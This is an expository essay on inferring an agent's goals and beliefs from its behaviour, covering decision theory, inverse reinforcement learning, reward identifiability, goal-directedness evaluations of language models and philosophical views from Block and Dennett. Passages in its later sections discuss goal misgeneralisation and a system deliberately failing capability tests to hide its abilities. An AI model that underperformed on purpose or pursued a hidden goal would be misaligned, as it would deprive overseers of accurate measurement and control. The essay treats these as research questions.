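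For example, an applicant gives herself a 50 per cent chance of getting a job, and values getting it at +1 and not getting it at −1. With c = 0.5, her credence that she will get the job becomes 75 per cent and the value of getting it becomes +0.67, while her credence that she won't becomes 25 per cent and the value of not getting it becomes −2. We can describe her either as evenly unsure or as optimistic and strongly averse to failure. c has to be 0 only if values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any other c would then make 1 + cV negative somewhere.

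### Do the numbers describe real beliefs?

A representation theorem proves that preferences of a certain kind can be described in terms of credences and utilities, but not that the agent has those credences. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers several theories that determine the same preferences, including one in which utilities depend on the state and one in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. It argues that these theories are not all psychologically equivalent. For example, someone who refuses an even bet may think she will probably lose, or she may know the odds and give extra weight to the worst outcome.

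McGregor and colleagues face more of this ambiguity than Savage does. Savage takes preferences as given, whereas they start from behaviour, and we can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour only if we already know its beliefs. In the classical theorems, simple formulas connect the alternative descriptions that fit the same preferences, but the teleo-environments that fit one policy may be of very different kinds. Researchers who infer a machine's reward function from its behaviour usually reduce the ambiguity by assuming they know its environment.

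Both descriptions in the umbrella table predict the same choices, so an observer who only wants to predict what a walker will choose can use either. Finding out what she believes requires other evidence. If she has just read a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain and repeats it when asked, we have good reason to attribute to her a credence of 0.2. Dennett's procedure also uses this sort of evidence, because we work out what an agent ought to believe from what it has been in a position to learn.

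### Writing a goal as a probability distribution

We have so far used probabilities to represent what an agent expects, but *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses them to represent what an agent favours. The idea comes from the theory of codes, in which common messages get short descriptions and rare messages get long ones. The best code for a distribution Q uses −log₂ Q(x) bits to describe an outcome x, ignoring rounding.

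Take any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, and define

Q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number of bits needed to describe x is then

−log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

An action a leads to various outcomes with various probabilities. If we average both sides over them, we get

expected description length = log₂ Z − EU(a)

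Z is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest expected description. Conversely, any distribution Q without zeros gives a utility function, u(x) = log₂ Q(x).

| Outcome | Utility | Q | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Biscuit | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

An even chance of cheese or nothing takes 1.81 bits to encode on average, the same as a guaranteed biscuit, and both have an expected utility of 1.

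The mouse does best by getting cheese every time, even though Q gives cheese a probability of only 4/7, so Q is neither a forecast nor a frequency the mouse is aiming for. Always getting cheese gives an average description length of 0.81 bits, while getting the outcomes with the probabilities in Q gives 1.38 bits, which is worse. The expected description length is the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, plus their *divergence* from Q. Matching Q reduces the divergence to zero but leaves 1.38 bits of entropy. johnswentworth shows that we can always redescribe the problem so that every action leaves the same entropy, by including every random event that might have affected the outcome. In the redescribed problem, the agent does try to make the world match a distribution as closely as possible.

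The probabilities in Q also don't measure how strongly the mouse wants cheese. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 raises the probability that Q gives to cheese from 4/7 to 0.999 without changing any of the mouse's choices. For a plain goal, with one utility inside the target and a lower one outside, scaling up the utilities concentrates Q more and more on the target.

A reader of the post objected that its title overstates the result. Suppose someone dislikes a random quarter of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of the world and likes the rest equally. Bringing about a state she likes narrows the possibilities only from 100 bits to 99.58, which is hardly compression. The proof still holds, since it concerns the average length in a code designed around her preferences, but the example shows that an optimised world need not be simple in any ordinary sense. Another reader asked about utilities without an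 upper limit. Such utilities can make Z infinite, and Q is then no longer a proper distribution, but we can still compare the code lengths for two outcomes because log₂ Z cancels.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference* explains behaviour using a distribution over preferred observations. In this theory, an organism reduces the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses, either by changing the model or by acting on the world. A common worry, which one reviewer raised about johnswentworth's post, is that such an organism should sit in a dark room, where it can predict everything.

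The answer depends on what the organism's model treats as normal. Suppose a mouse's preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. Staying in a dark corner without food costs −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits of surprise. Searching a place where the mouse has a 0.7 chance of finding food costs 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.3 = 1.1 bits, so it leaves the corner. (Active inference also gives credit for what the mouse would learn by searching.)

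This calculation uses two distributions. The 0.7 is what the mouse expects if it searches, and the 0.9 represents what it prefers. If a single distribution represented both, the mouse would be 90 per cent confident of finding food in the empty corner. Writers on active inference often call both distributions beliefs, but the mouse should revise only the 0.7 when it learns how much food there is.

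### Three probabilities

An observer can also assign a probability to the system having the goal. Orseau and colleagues calculated such a probability when they compared agents with devices. It reflects the observer's evidence about the mouse, not the mouse's beliefs about the world or its preferences.

One trial in the two-way grid affects the three probabilities differently. The mouse starts with a credence of 0.7 that the cheese is on the left. The distribution that encodes its target gives getting cheese a probability of 0.9. An observer who knows the mouse's credence starts with a probability of 0.5 that it wants cheese and 0.5 that it moves at random. A mouse that wants cheese would go left with probability 0.9, allowing for mistakes, and an aimless one would do so with probability 0.5. The mouse goes left and finds no cheese.

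| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse's credence that the cheese is on the left | 0.7 | 0 |
| The probability of cheese in the distribution that encodes its target | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The observer's probability that the mouse wants cheese | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The mouse learns that the cheese isn't on the left, and its preference for cheese stays the same. The observer's probability that the mouse wants cheese rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64, because going left was the sensible choice for a mouse that wants cheese, even though it failed. The observer can be 64 per cent sure that the mouse wants cheese whether the mouse wants it more than anything else or not at all.

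## What can behaviour alone not tell us about a goal?

The observer in that trial had only two hypotheses to compare, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that moves at random. More often the observer also has to work out what the goal is. Computer scientists call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from a policy, or a record of behaviour, and looking for a reward that the policy would maximise.

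In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer rewards from behaviour. A machine could then learn a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist could find out what a natural system is optimising. But in every version of the problem they considered, many different rewards fitted the same behaviour.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest reward that makes the observed policy optimal is zero everywhere, but it makes every other policy optimal too. To address this, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy does much better than its alternatives. They also preferred rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These preferences select a reward, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

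Other rewards look very different from the true one and still make the same policy optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a way to produce them called *potential-based shaping*. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The number γ is the *discount factor*. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.

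Suppose a mouse's world has three states: a nest, a tunnel and a larder with cheese, where the episode ends. The mouse gets a reward of 8 for entering the larder and nothing for any other move, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. We give the tunnel a potential of 8 and the other two states a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 |
| Nest to tunnel | 0 | 4 |
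| Stay in the tunnel | 0 | −4 |
| Tunnel to nest | 0 | −8 |
| Tunnel to larder | 8 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the mouse gets 4 for entering the tunnel and nothing for reaching the cheese, and it loses points if it stays in the tunnel or turns back. Going straight to the larder is still the best policy, and its value from the nest is unchanged: 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 under the original reward, and 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 under the shaped one. The value stays the same because the loss on leaving a state cancels what the mouse gained from that state's potential on entering.

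Without the penalties, the mouse could collect the 4 again and again by running between nest and tunnel. That would be worth 4 + 1 + ¼ + … = 5⅓, so the mouse would never go to the larder. Engineers who add rewards to speed up a machine's learning have run into this kind of bug, which Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to explain. They proved that, apart from rescaling, potential-based shaping is the only change to a reward that is sure to preserve the best policy if we know nothing about the environment.

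If we do know the environment, even more rewards fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues them for several kinds of data. For example, suppose a lever delivers cheese or a biscuit with equal probability. Only the average of the two rewards affects whether the mouse presses it, so a reward of 10 for cheese and 2 for a biscuit fits its behaviour as well as 2 for cheese and 10 for a biscuit.

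Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity matters for some uses but not others. As long as the lever works as before, both versions lead to the same choice. If someone refills the machine with only biscuits, pressing the lever is worth 2 in the first version and 10 in the second, so a mouse with an alternative worth 5 would press it only in the second.

### Choosing the experiments

An observer who can change the environment can remove much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and choose a shortest path through y when there is one. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that y does attract it. In another maze, the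 agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must then be at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) times the reward at x.

Amin and Singh also work out how many experiments are needed if the experimenter can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state, and the same method finds the least rewarding one. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, as when we measured the traveller's utility for Bangkok. Adjusting the odds after each choice halves the uncertainty about that state's reward. For 100 states, about 21 experiments would find every reward to within one per cent of the range.

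Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. An experimenter who can use several mazes should choose each one to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

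Some ambiguity remains no matter how many mazes we use. A reward of zero everywhere still fits the behaviour, and so does the true reward multiplied by any positive number. Amin and Singh also assume that reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. This excludes the shaped reward in the table, which gives the agent 4 for moving from the nest to the tunnel and −4 for waiting in the tunnel.

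Their most important assumption is that the agent behaves optimally in every maze. Arghal and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents built on language models, and it certainly doesn't hold for people.

### The mouse that always gets it wrong

Once we allow for an agent's mistakes, we have to infer both what it wants and how it turns that into actions from a single policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second the *planner*. A planner takes a reward and produces a policy, and it includes all the agent's skills and biases. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

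Take the mouse in the two-way grid that always goes to the cheese. At least four accounts fit everything it does.

| Account | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| It wants cheese and is rational | Chooses the best action | +1 with cheese, −1 without |
| It wants to avoid cheese and is perfectly incompetent | Chooses the worst action | −1 with cheese, +1 without |
| It has no goal | Goes towards cheese, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
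| It wants to make exactly these moves | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that it in fact makes |

Moving the walls doesn't help us choose between the first two accounts, because a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst option will also find its way round any wall to the cheese.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account, as measured by description length, does not tell us which goal an agent has. We can turn the rational mouse into the incompetent one by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, which adds a few bits at most.

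The account with no goal is also short, even in Campolo's large maze, where a table of moves would be far longer than the program that searches for the exit. The planner in this account can contain that program as a fixed rule and run it whatever reward we give it. Similarly, a device could contain a planner once Orseau and colleagues allowed devices to be any computer program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for people, the sensible account is probably longer than these strange ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias has to include its size in each case, while the account on which people want to do exactly what they do can leave that out. Armstrong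 and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, partly because nobody has precisely defined a sensible account.

They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has three kings and two tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Opposite goals, combined with different beliefs, lead to the same call, as they did for the walker with the umbrella. We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but we could infer her goal from that only by assuming that she then chooses sensibly.

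### What assumptions can add

This argument may seem to prove too much, because similar reasoning would imply that physics is impossible. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, but we could just as well invent a "law" that lists everything that happens.

All four accounts predict the same moves, so any of them will do for predicting the mouse, but to help it we need to know which one is right. On the first account we should give it cheese, on the second we should take the cheese away, and on the third it makes no difference. If we can't rule out any reward function, then for anything we do on an agent's behalf, some reward function makes it a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

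To infer a goal from behaviour, we must also assume something about the planner or the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share many of them, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

The most common assumption is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions. This excludes the incompetent mouse, and in MEG it amounts to requiring a positive β. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose someone who wants to stop smoking gives in on 20 evenings in a row. If we assume that people act against their goal with probability 0.2 each evening, independently of other evenings, then the 20 lapses are about a trillion times more likely for someone who wants to smoke than for someone who wants to stop (0.8²⁰ / 0.2²⁰).

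*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward* (2019) explores learning the biases too. One method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Another uses cases in which we already know the reward. Suppose a mouse runs away from cheese, either because it dislikes cheese or because it is incompetent. We can keep it without water for a few hours and then offer it some. If it goes straight to the water, its planner works, so it probably dislikes cheese. This assumes that a thirsty mouse wants water and plans in the same way for water as for cheese.

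If we know what the bias is, we may learn more about an agent's goal from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent could reach either of two rewards, but only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't infer from its choice which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

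### A known goal in a new environment

Even if we know what an agent wants and that it chooses rationally, we may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new, because we don't know what it believes about the new place. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much we can predict.

They assume that an AI system acts on an internal model of how the world works. The system is *grounded* in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision there. Training might achieve this by letting the system try every decision many times. The system is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if we can rule out at least one particular decision there under every internal model that fits what we have observed.

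Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The table shows how many of every five patients each treatment helps.

| | 2 patients with good blood pressure | 3 other patients | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Treatment B may not be the best choice for them, even though it did better overall and among patients with good blood pressure. Patients whose blood pressure was already good may differ from the others, in fitness for example, and that may be why the treatment helped them. The system has no data on how the other three respond when a drug improves their blood pressure, so its model may imply that a treatment would help all three or none.

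According to the system's model, then, treatment A could help between one and four of the five patients, and treatment B between two and five. The *preference gap* between two treatments is the difference in the success rates that the system expects. The guaranteed gap is its lowest possible value:

B over A: 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4

A over B: 1/5 − 5/5 = −0.8

We could exclude either treatment if the other's guaranteed gap over it were positive. Both guaranteed gaps are negative, so we can't exclude A or B, even though we know the system's goal and its whole record. The record still narrows the range of possible gaps, which could otherwise be as low as −1.

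We can predict more if the new environment resembles the old one. Suppose nine patients in ten already had good blood pressure, and treatment B helped eight of those nine while treatment A helped two. The drug now makes a difference for only one patient in ten. Treatment B must help at least eight in ten, and A at most three, so the gap is at least 0.5 and we know the system will choose B. Observing the system in several environments can also narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, we can never exclude any decision.

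These results assume that the system knows about the drug, always maximises expected utility given its beliefs, and cares about the measure of success we record. Relaxing these assumptions widens the range. For example, if the system's beliefs about the old environment can be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the guaranteed gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

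Behaviour reveals even less about some beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have had the same outcome had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with a system believing that group membership makes no difference to the outcome, so behaviour alone can never show that the system means to be unfair in this sense.

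### Two goals with the same training record

A system may also have learned to pursue a goal other than the one we measure. Suppose a mouse has learned to run mazes in which the cheese is always in the north-east corner. Its behaviour fits "go to the cheese" and "go to the north-east corner" equally well. To find out which goal it learned, we have to test it in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

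In 2022 two groups of researchers described AI systems that had learned the wrong one of two such goals, a problem that became known as *goal misgeneralisation*. One system had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the end, even though they had correctly set the reward for getting the coin.

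Later work has examined how much an observer can still predict in such cases. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical system pursues its own measure of health, and that when the recorded measure shows a patient to be healthy, the system's measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The guaranteed gaps are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both gaps are −1 and the record is useless for prediction.

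Arghal and colleagues found something similar in 2026. They told a language model only to reach a goal square, but it favoured a path with a useless key on it. It reached the goal square in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without. With only about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, but the preference for the key's path is harder to attribute to chance.

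### Failure and lack of skill

The system in the video game jumped over obstacles competently on its way past the coin, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain why it failed to get the coin. Usually it is harder to tell whether a system failed from lack of skill or lack of interest, and MEG doesn't distinguish between them.

Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it has been given, and measure it as

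GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17, and its towers average 16.5. The model gains 1.5 of the 2 centimetres its skill allows over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A better measurer might reach 17.5, but the score is based on the 17 centimetres that this model's own skill allows.

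To estimate what a model's abilities allow, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that makes full use of those abilities. The tasks took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high:

- *Information gathering*: build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements with a typical error of 10 per cent. The model may measure as often as it likes.
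- *Cognitive effort*: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: work out the two towers and then build them, while a fifth of the model's actions turn into random ones and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
- *Combined task*: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The tests, run in the spring of 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably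 measure them again, and then built uneven towers. Two of its readings differed by only 0.12 centimetres, although a single reading was typically off by nearly a centimetre.

The models' goal-directedness scores did not simply reflect how well they did the planning and building task. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high for goal-directedness because they built as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models in the full task.

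A drop in performance over long conversations doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The experimenters led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it close to what its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something about the model and not only about the task.

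The scores apply only to the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be competently pursuing brevity instead. The method also requires a model to know how the parts of the task fit together. If it doesn't, a low score may reflect poor planning rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on the two-tower tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

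In 2026, Arghal and colleagues dealt with ability differently. They let their model see the whole grid, so that it didn't need to remember or explore, and tested it on 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls. The model chose wrong moves more often when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this pattern from a model that is trying to reach the goal square but sometimes lacks the skill. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

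A system might fail a test deliberately if failing served some other goal, and neither method would detect this. If it also deliberately underperformed when tested on the separate parts, the experimenters would underestimate its abilities, and it could score near 1 for a goal it was avoiding. Arghal and colleagues cite the possibility of deliberate failure as one reason to examine a model's internal activity as well as its moves.

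## Does a goal have to be represented inside the system?

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses alike, one using minimax and the other a lookup table. The table contains a move for each of a few thousand positions but nothing about their purpose. Shah imagines reversing the winning rule so that a player who gets three in a row loses. The minimax player adapts, but the table player keeps completing lines and loses to almost anyone.

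A programmer could give the table player a second table for the reversed rule and a switch to select the right table. The enlarged program would handle the change as well as the minimax player does, so handling the change does not establish that the minimax player has the goal of winning and the table player has no goal. The enlarged program would fail under a third rule, such as one that awards the game to whoever takes three corners, until the programmer added a third table. For any finite list of rules, some table matches the minimax player on all of them, so nobody can tell the two programs apart by testing them only on those rules.

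A reader of Shah's post pointed out that making such a table takes goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal distinguishes these moves from the other possible ones, but replied that the program need not contain that goal. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, makes a similar point about organisms and machines in general. A system with only reflexes, like the newly hatched turtles, can look as if it deliberates when it is in its usual surroundings.

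### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of a lookup table, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies convincing, they might write the replies a particular person, such as someone's Aunt Bertha, would give.

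When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the string's second sentence. After each later message, it does the same with the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far. It can hold a sensible conversation whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation started.

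A two-way radio also gives sensible replies that someone else thought of, but only after that person hears the question. Block's machine can reply without anyone hearing the question, so the machine itself has the capacity to converse sensibly. If that capacity were enough for intelligence, the machine would be intelligent.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, so a conversation of 100 sentences allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. A defender of the definition could add that an intelligent system must avoid such enormous searches, but they would then be conceding Block's point that intelligence depends on how a system works inside.

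He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule out intelligence. He allows that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently.

We can ask the same question about goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha would spend the whole hour trying to get the judge to visit her. The machine has a reply to every excuse, and "it wants the judge to visit" predicts its replies as well as it would predict hers. Someone who agrees with Block about intelligence will probably think Bertha has this goal and the machine doesn't. If that is right, no range of behaviour guarantees that a system has a goal of its own.

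Real machines can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, however, so one that could answer every excuse would have to work out its answers from something much smaller. Sensible behaviour in many unfamiliar situations is therefore good evidence about what happens inside a system, although it isn't proof.

### Is the pattern enough?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) starts from the pattern in behaviour and asks what else it would need to be real. He says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He prints rectangles of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, then flips some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions, so the bars are really there even in an imperfect rectangle.

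His larger example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. The only rule is that at every step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. Yet one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of shapes that move and collide on the grid, and this computer could run a chess program. It would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

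An observer who knows only the rule can predict every cell exactly, but has to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. If the observer realises that the grid is playing chess, they can look for a good move and predict that instead. Dennett thinks this huge reduction in calculation is reason enough to call the pattern real.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stricter view. According to Dennett, Fodor thought beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains matching structures, written in an inner language of thought. The pattern would then exist in pure form inside the head, and slips and distractions would blur it in behaviour, just as the random flips blur the printed bars.

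Dennett replies that clear patterns can also come from messy processes. He scatters black dots more densely in some places than others, then repeatedly picks a small group of dots and gives them all the group's majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although nothing in the process specifies an edge. A rule of good reasoning could similarly govern someone's thinking. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics because natural selection favoured wings that did, and the birds don't need to represent those principles.

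Fodor's side can object that a mere pattern doesn't cause anything, whereas people's desires make them act. Dennett answers with the example of a restaurant that puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people there read English, and changing its meaning would affect the size of the crowd more than changing its lettering. We can therefore test what difference the resulting belief makes without knowing how any brain stores it. To say that the belief draws the crowd is a causal claim, but it doesn't identify the part of the brain that does the causing.

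Dennett accepts that his view allows two observers to attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman and both predict her well over many years, even if they disagree about some of her most important decisions. Each would treat the other's successes as noise. He thinks there might then be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test that still doesn't require an inner language. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short program can interpret it that way. For example, we can read a chess game off the Game of Life using a key that matches shapes to pieces and moves, but reading one into the ripples on a pond would require a key about as long as the game itself.

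### Why a goal might need a place of its own

The way goals combine is a reason to expect a system to represent them internally. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large piece and a small pink one in another. It makes a different detour each time. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

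Goals also combine with new knowledge to change behaviour. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Psychologists use this effect to distinguish goals from habits. They move the water in a maze a rat has learned, or make a reward worthless, and see whether the rat changes its behaviour with little further training. If it keeps running to the old place, it is probably following a habit.

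A table could pass these tests too, but it would have to be very large. With 20 things a rat might want, there are over a million combinations, each with its own best route. A rat that represents the 20 things separately and can plan doesn't need such a table. Abel and Ho see combination and control over behaviour as central to goals, but don't offer them as a strict definition.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They wanted to know when training a neural network might produce an optimiser with an objective of its own. The minimax player meets their definition, but the table player and the bottle cap don't.

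Shah thinks such a search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directed behaviour. A program could search its list of actions for one whose name begins with A, which hardly seems like pursuing a goal. A reader suggested excluding this case by forbidding objectives that depend on how we label the actions. People are a harder case for the definition. Many of them pursue goals, but Shah thinks their brains have no built-in goal for choosing actions.

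Adam Shimi, one of the reviewers who listed the five properties of goal-directed systems, took the opposite position in 2020, arguing that goal-directedness is behavioural, not structural. This view is attractive partly because two systems that would do the same thing in every situation are equally useful and equally dangerous, whatever is inside them. Xu and Rivera propose a behavioural measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). It is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states, so a table and a search with the same policy would get the same score.

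These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* separates the two. It calls a system *behaviourally* goal-directed if a goal helps us predict what it does, and *mechanistically* goal-directed if a goal helps us predict how it works inside. In the mechanistic case, we expect to find a compact part that encodes the goal and another part that pursues it. A program that gets through a maze might search systematically or use good rules of thumb, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

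Whether behaviourally goal-directed systems are usually mechanistically goal-directed too is then an empirical question. The post conjectures that they are when the goal is sufficiently complicated and the environments sufficiently varied. Abel and Ho's rat example suggests why, since ready-made responses stop covering every case as the number of combinations grows. But nobody knows how much complexity and variety a large collection of rules of thumb can handle.

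### Goal slots and tangles of habits

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a spectrum from *clean* to *messy* goal-directedness. A system with clean goal-directedness has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that uses its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan to pursue whatever is in the slot, so we could replace the goal without changing the engine. Messy goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances.

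Carlsmith places humans somewhere between explicit planning and habit. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they can also walk past a jar of cookies and take one without thinking. An experienced bond trader may do better by following instinct than by reasoning about every trade, but the same instincts could fail in another market. Varied environments favour explicit planning, and the need to act quickly in a familiar environment favours habits, so Carlsmith expects even fairly advanced AI systems to keep some of both.

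In a messy system, we may be unable to separate goals from abilities. Carlsmith imagines two men who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob may do the job worse than Fred even if he tries just as hard, because his compassion makes him hesitate and distracts him. If we described Bob as having a general ability to do farm work and a separate charitable goal, we would overestimate how well he would do.

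A goal can therefore help us predict a system's behaviour even if the system doesn't represent that goal separately. But such predictions are more likely to fail when circumstances change, because behaviour that served the goal in familiar situations may not serve it in new ones. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, which adapts to many situations in ways that help it win but is brittle in others.

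### Can we read beliefs from internal states?

If we know everything that happens inside a system, we can check whether its states behave as beliefs should. Biehl and Virgo (2022) work out such a test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which an agent collects rewards but can't see the whole state of its surroundings.) We assign a belief to each internal state. The assignment is *consistent* if, whenever an input changes the system's state, the new belief is what Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input. The system counts as an agent if its outputs are also optimal given those beliefs and some reward.

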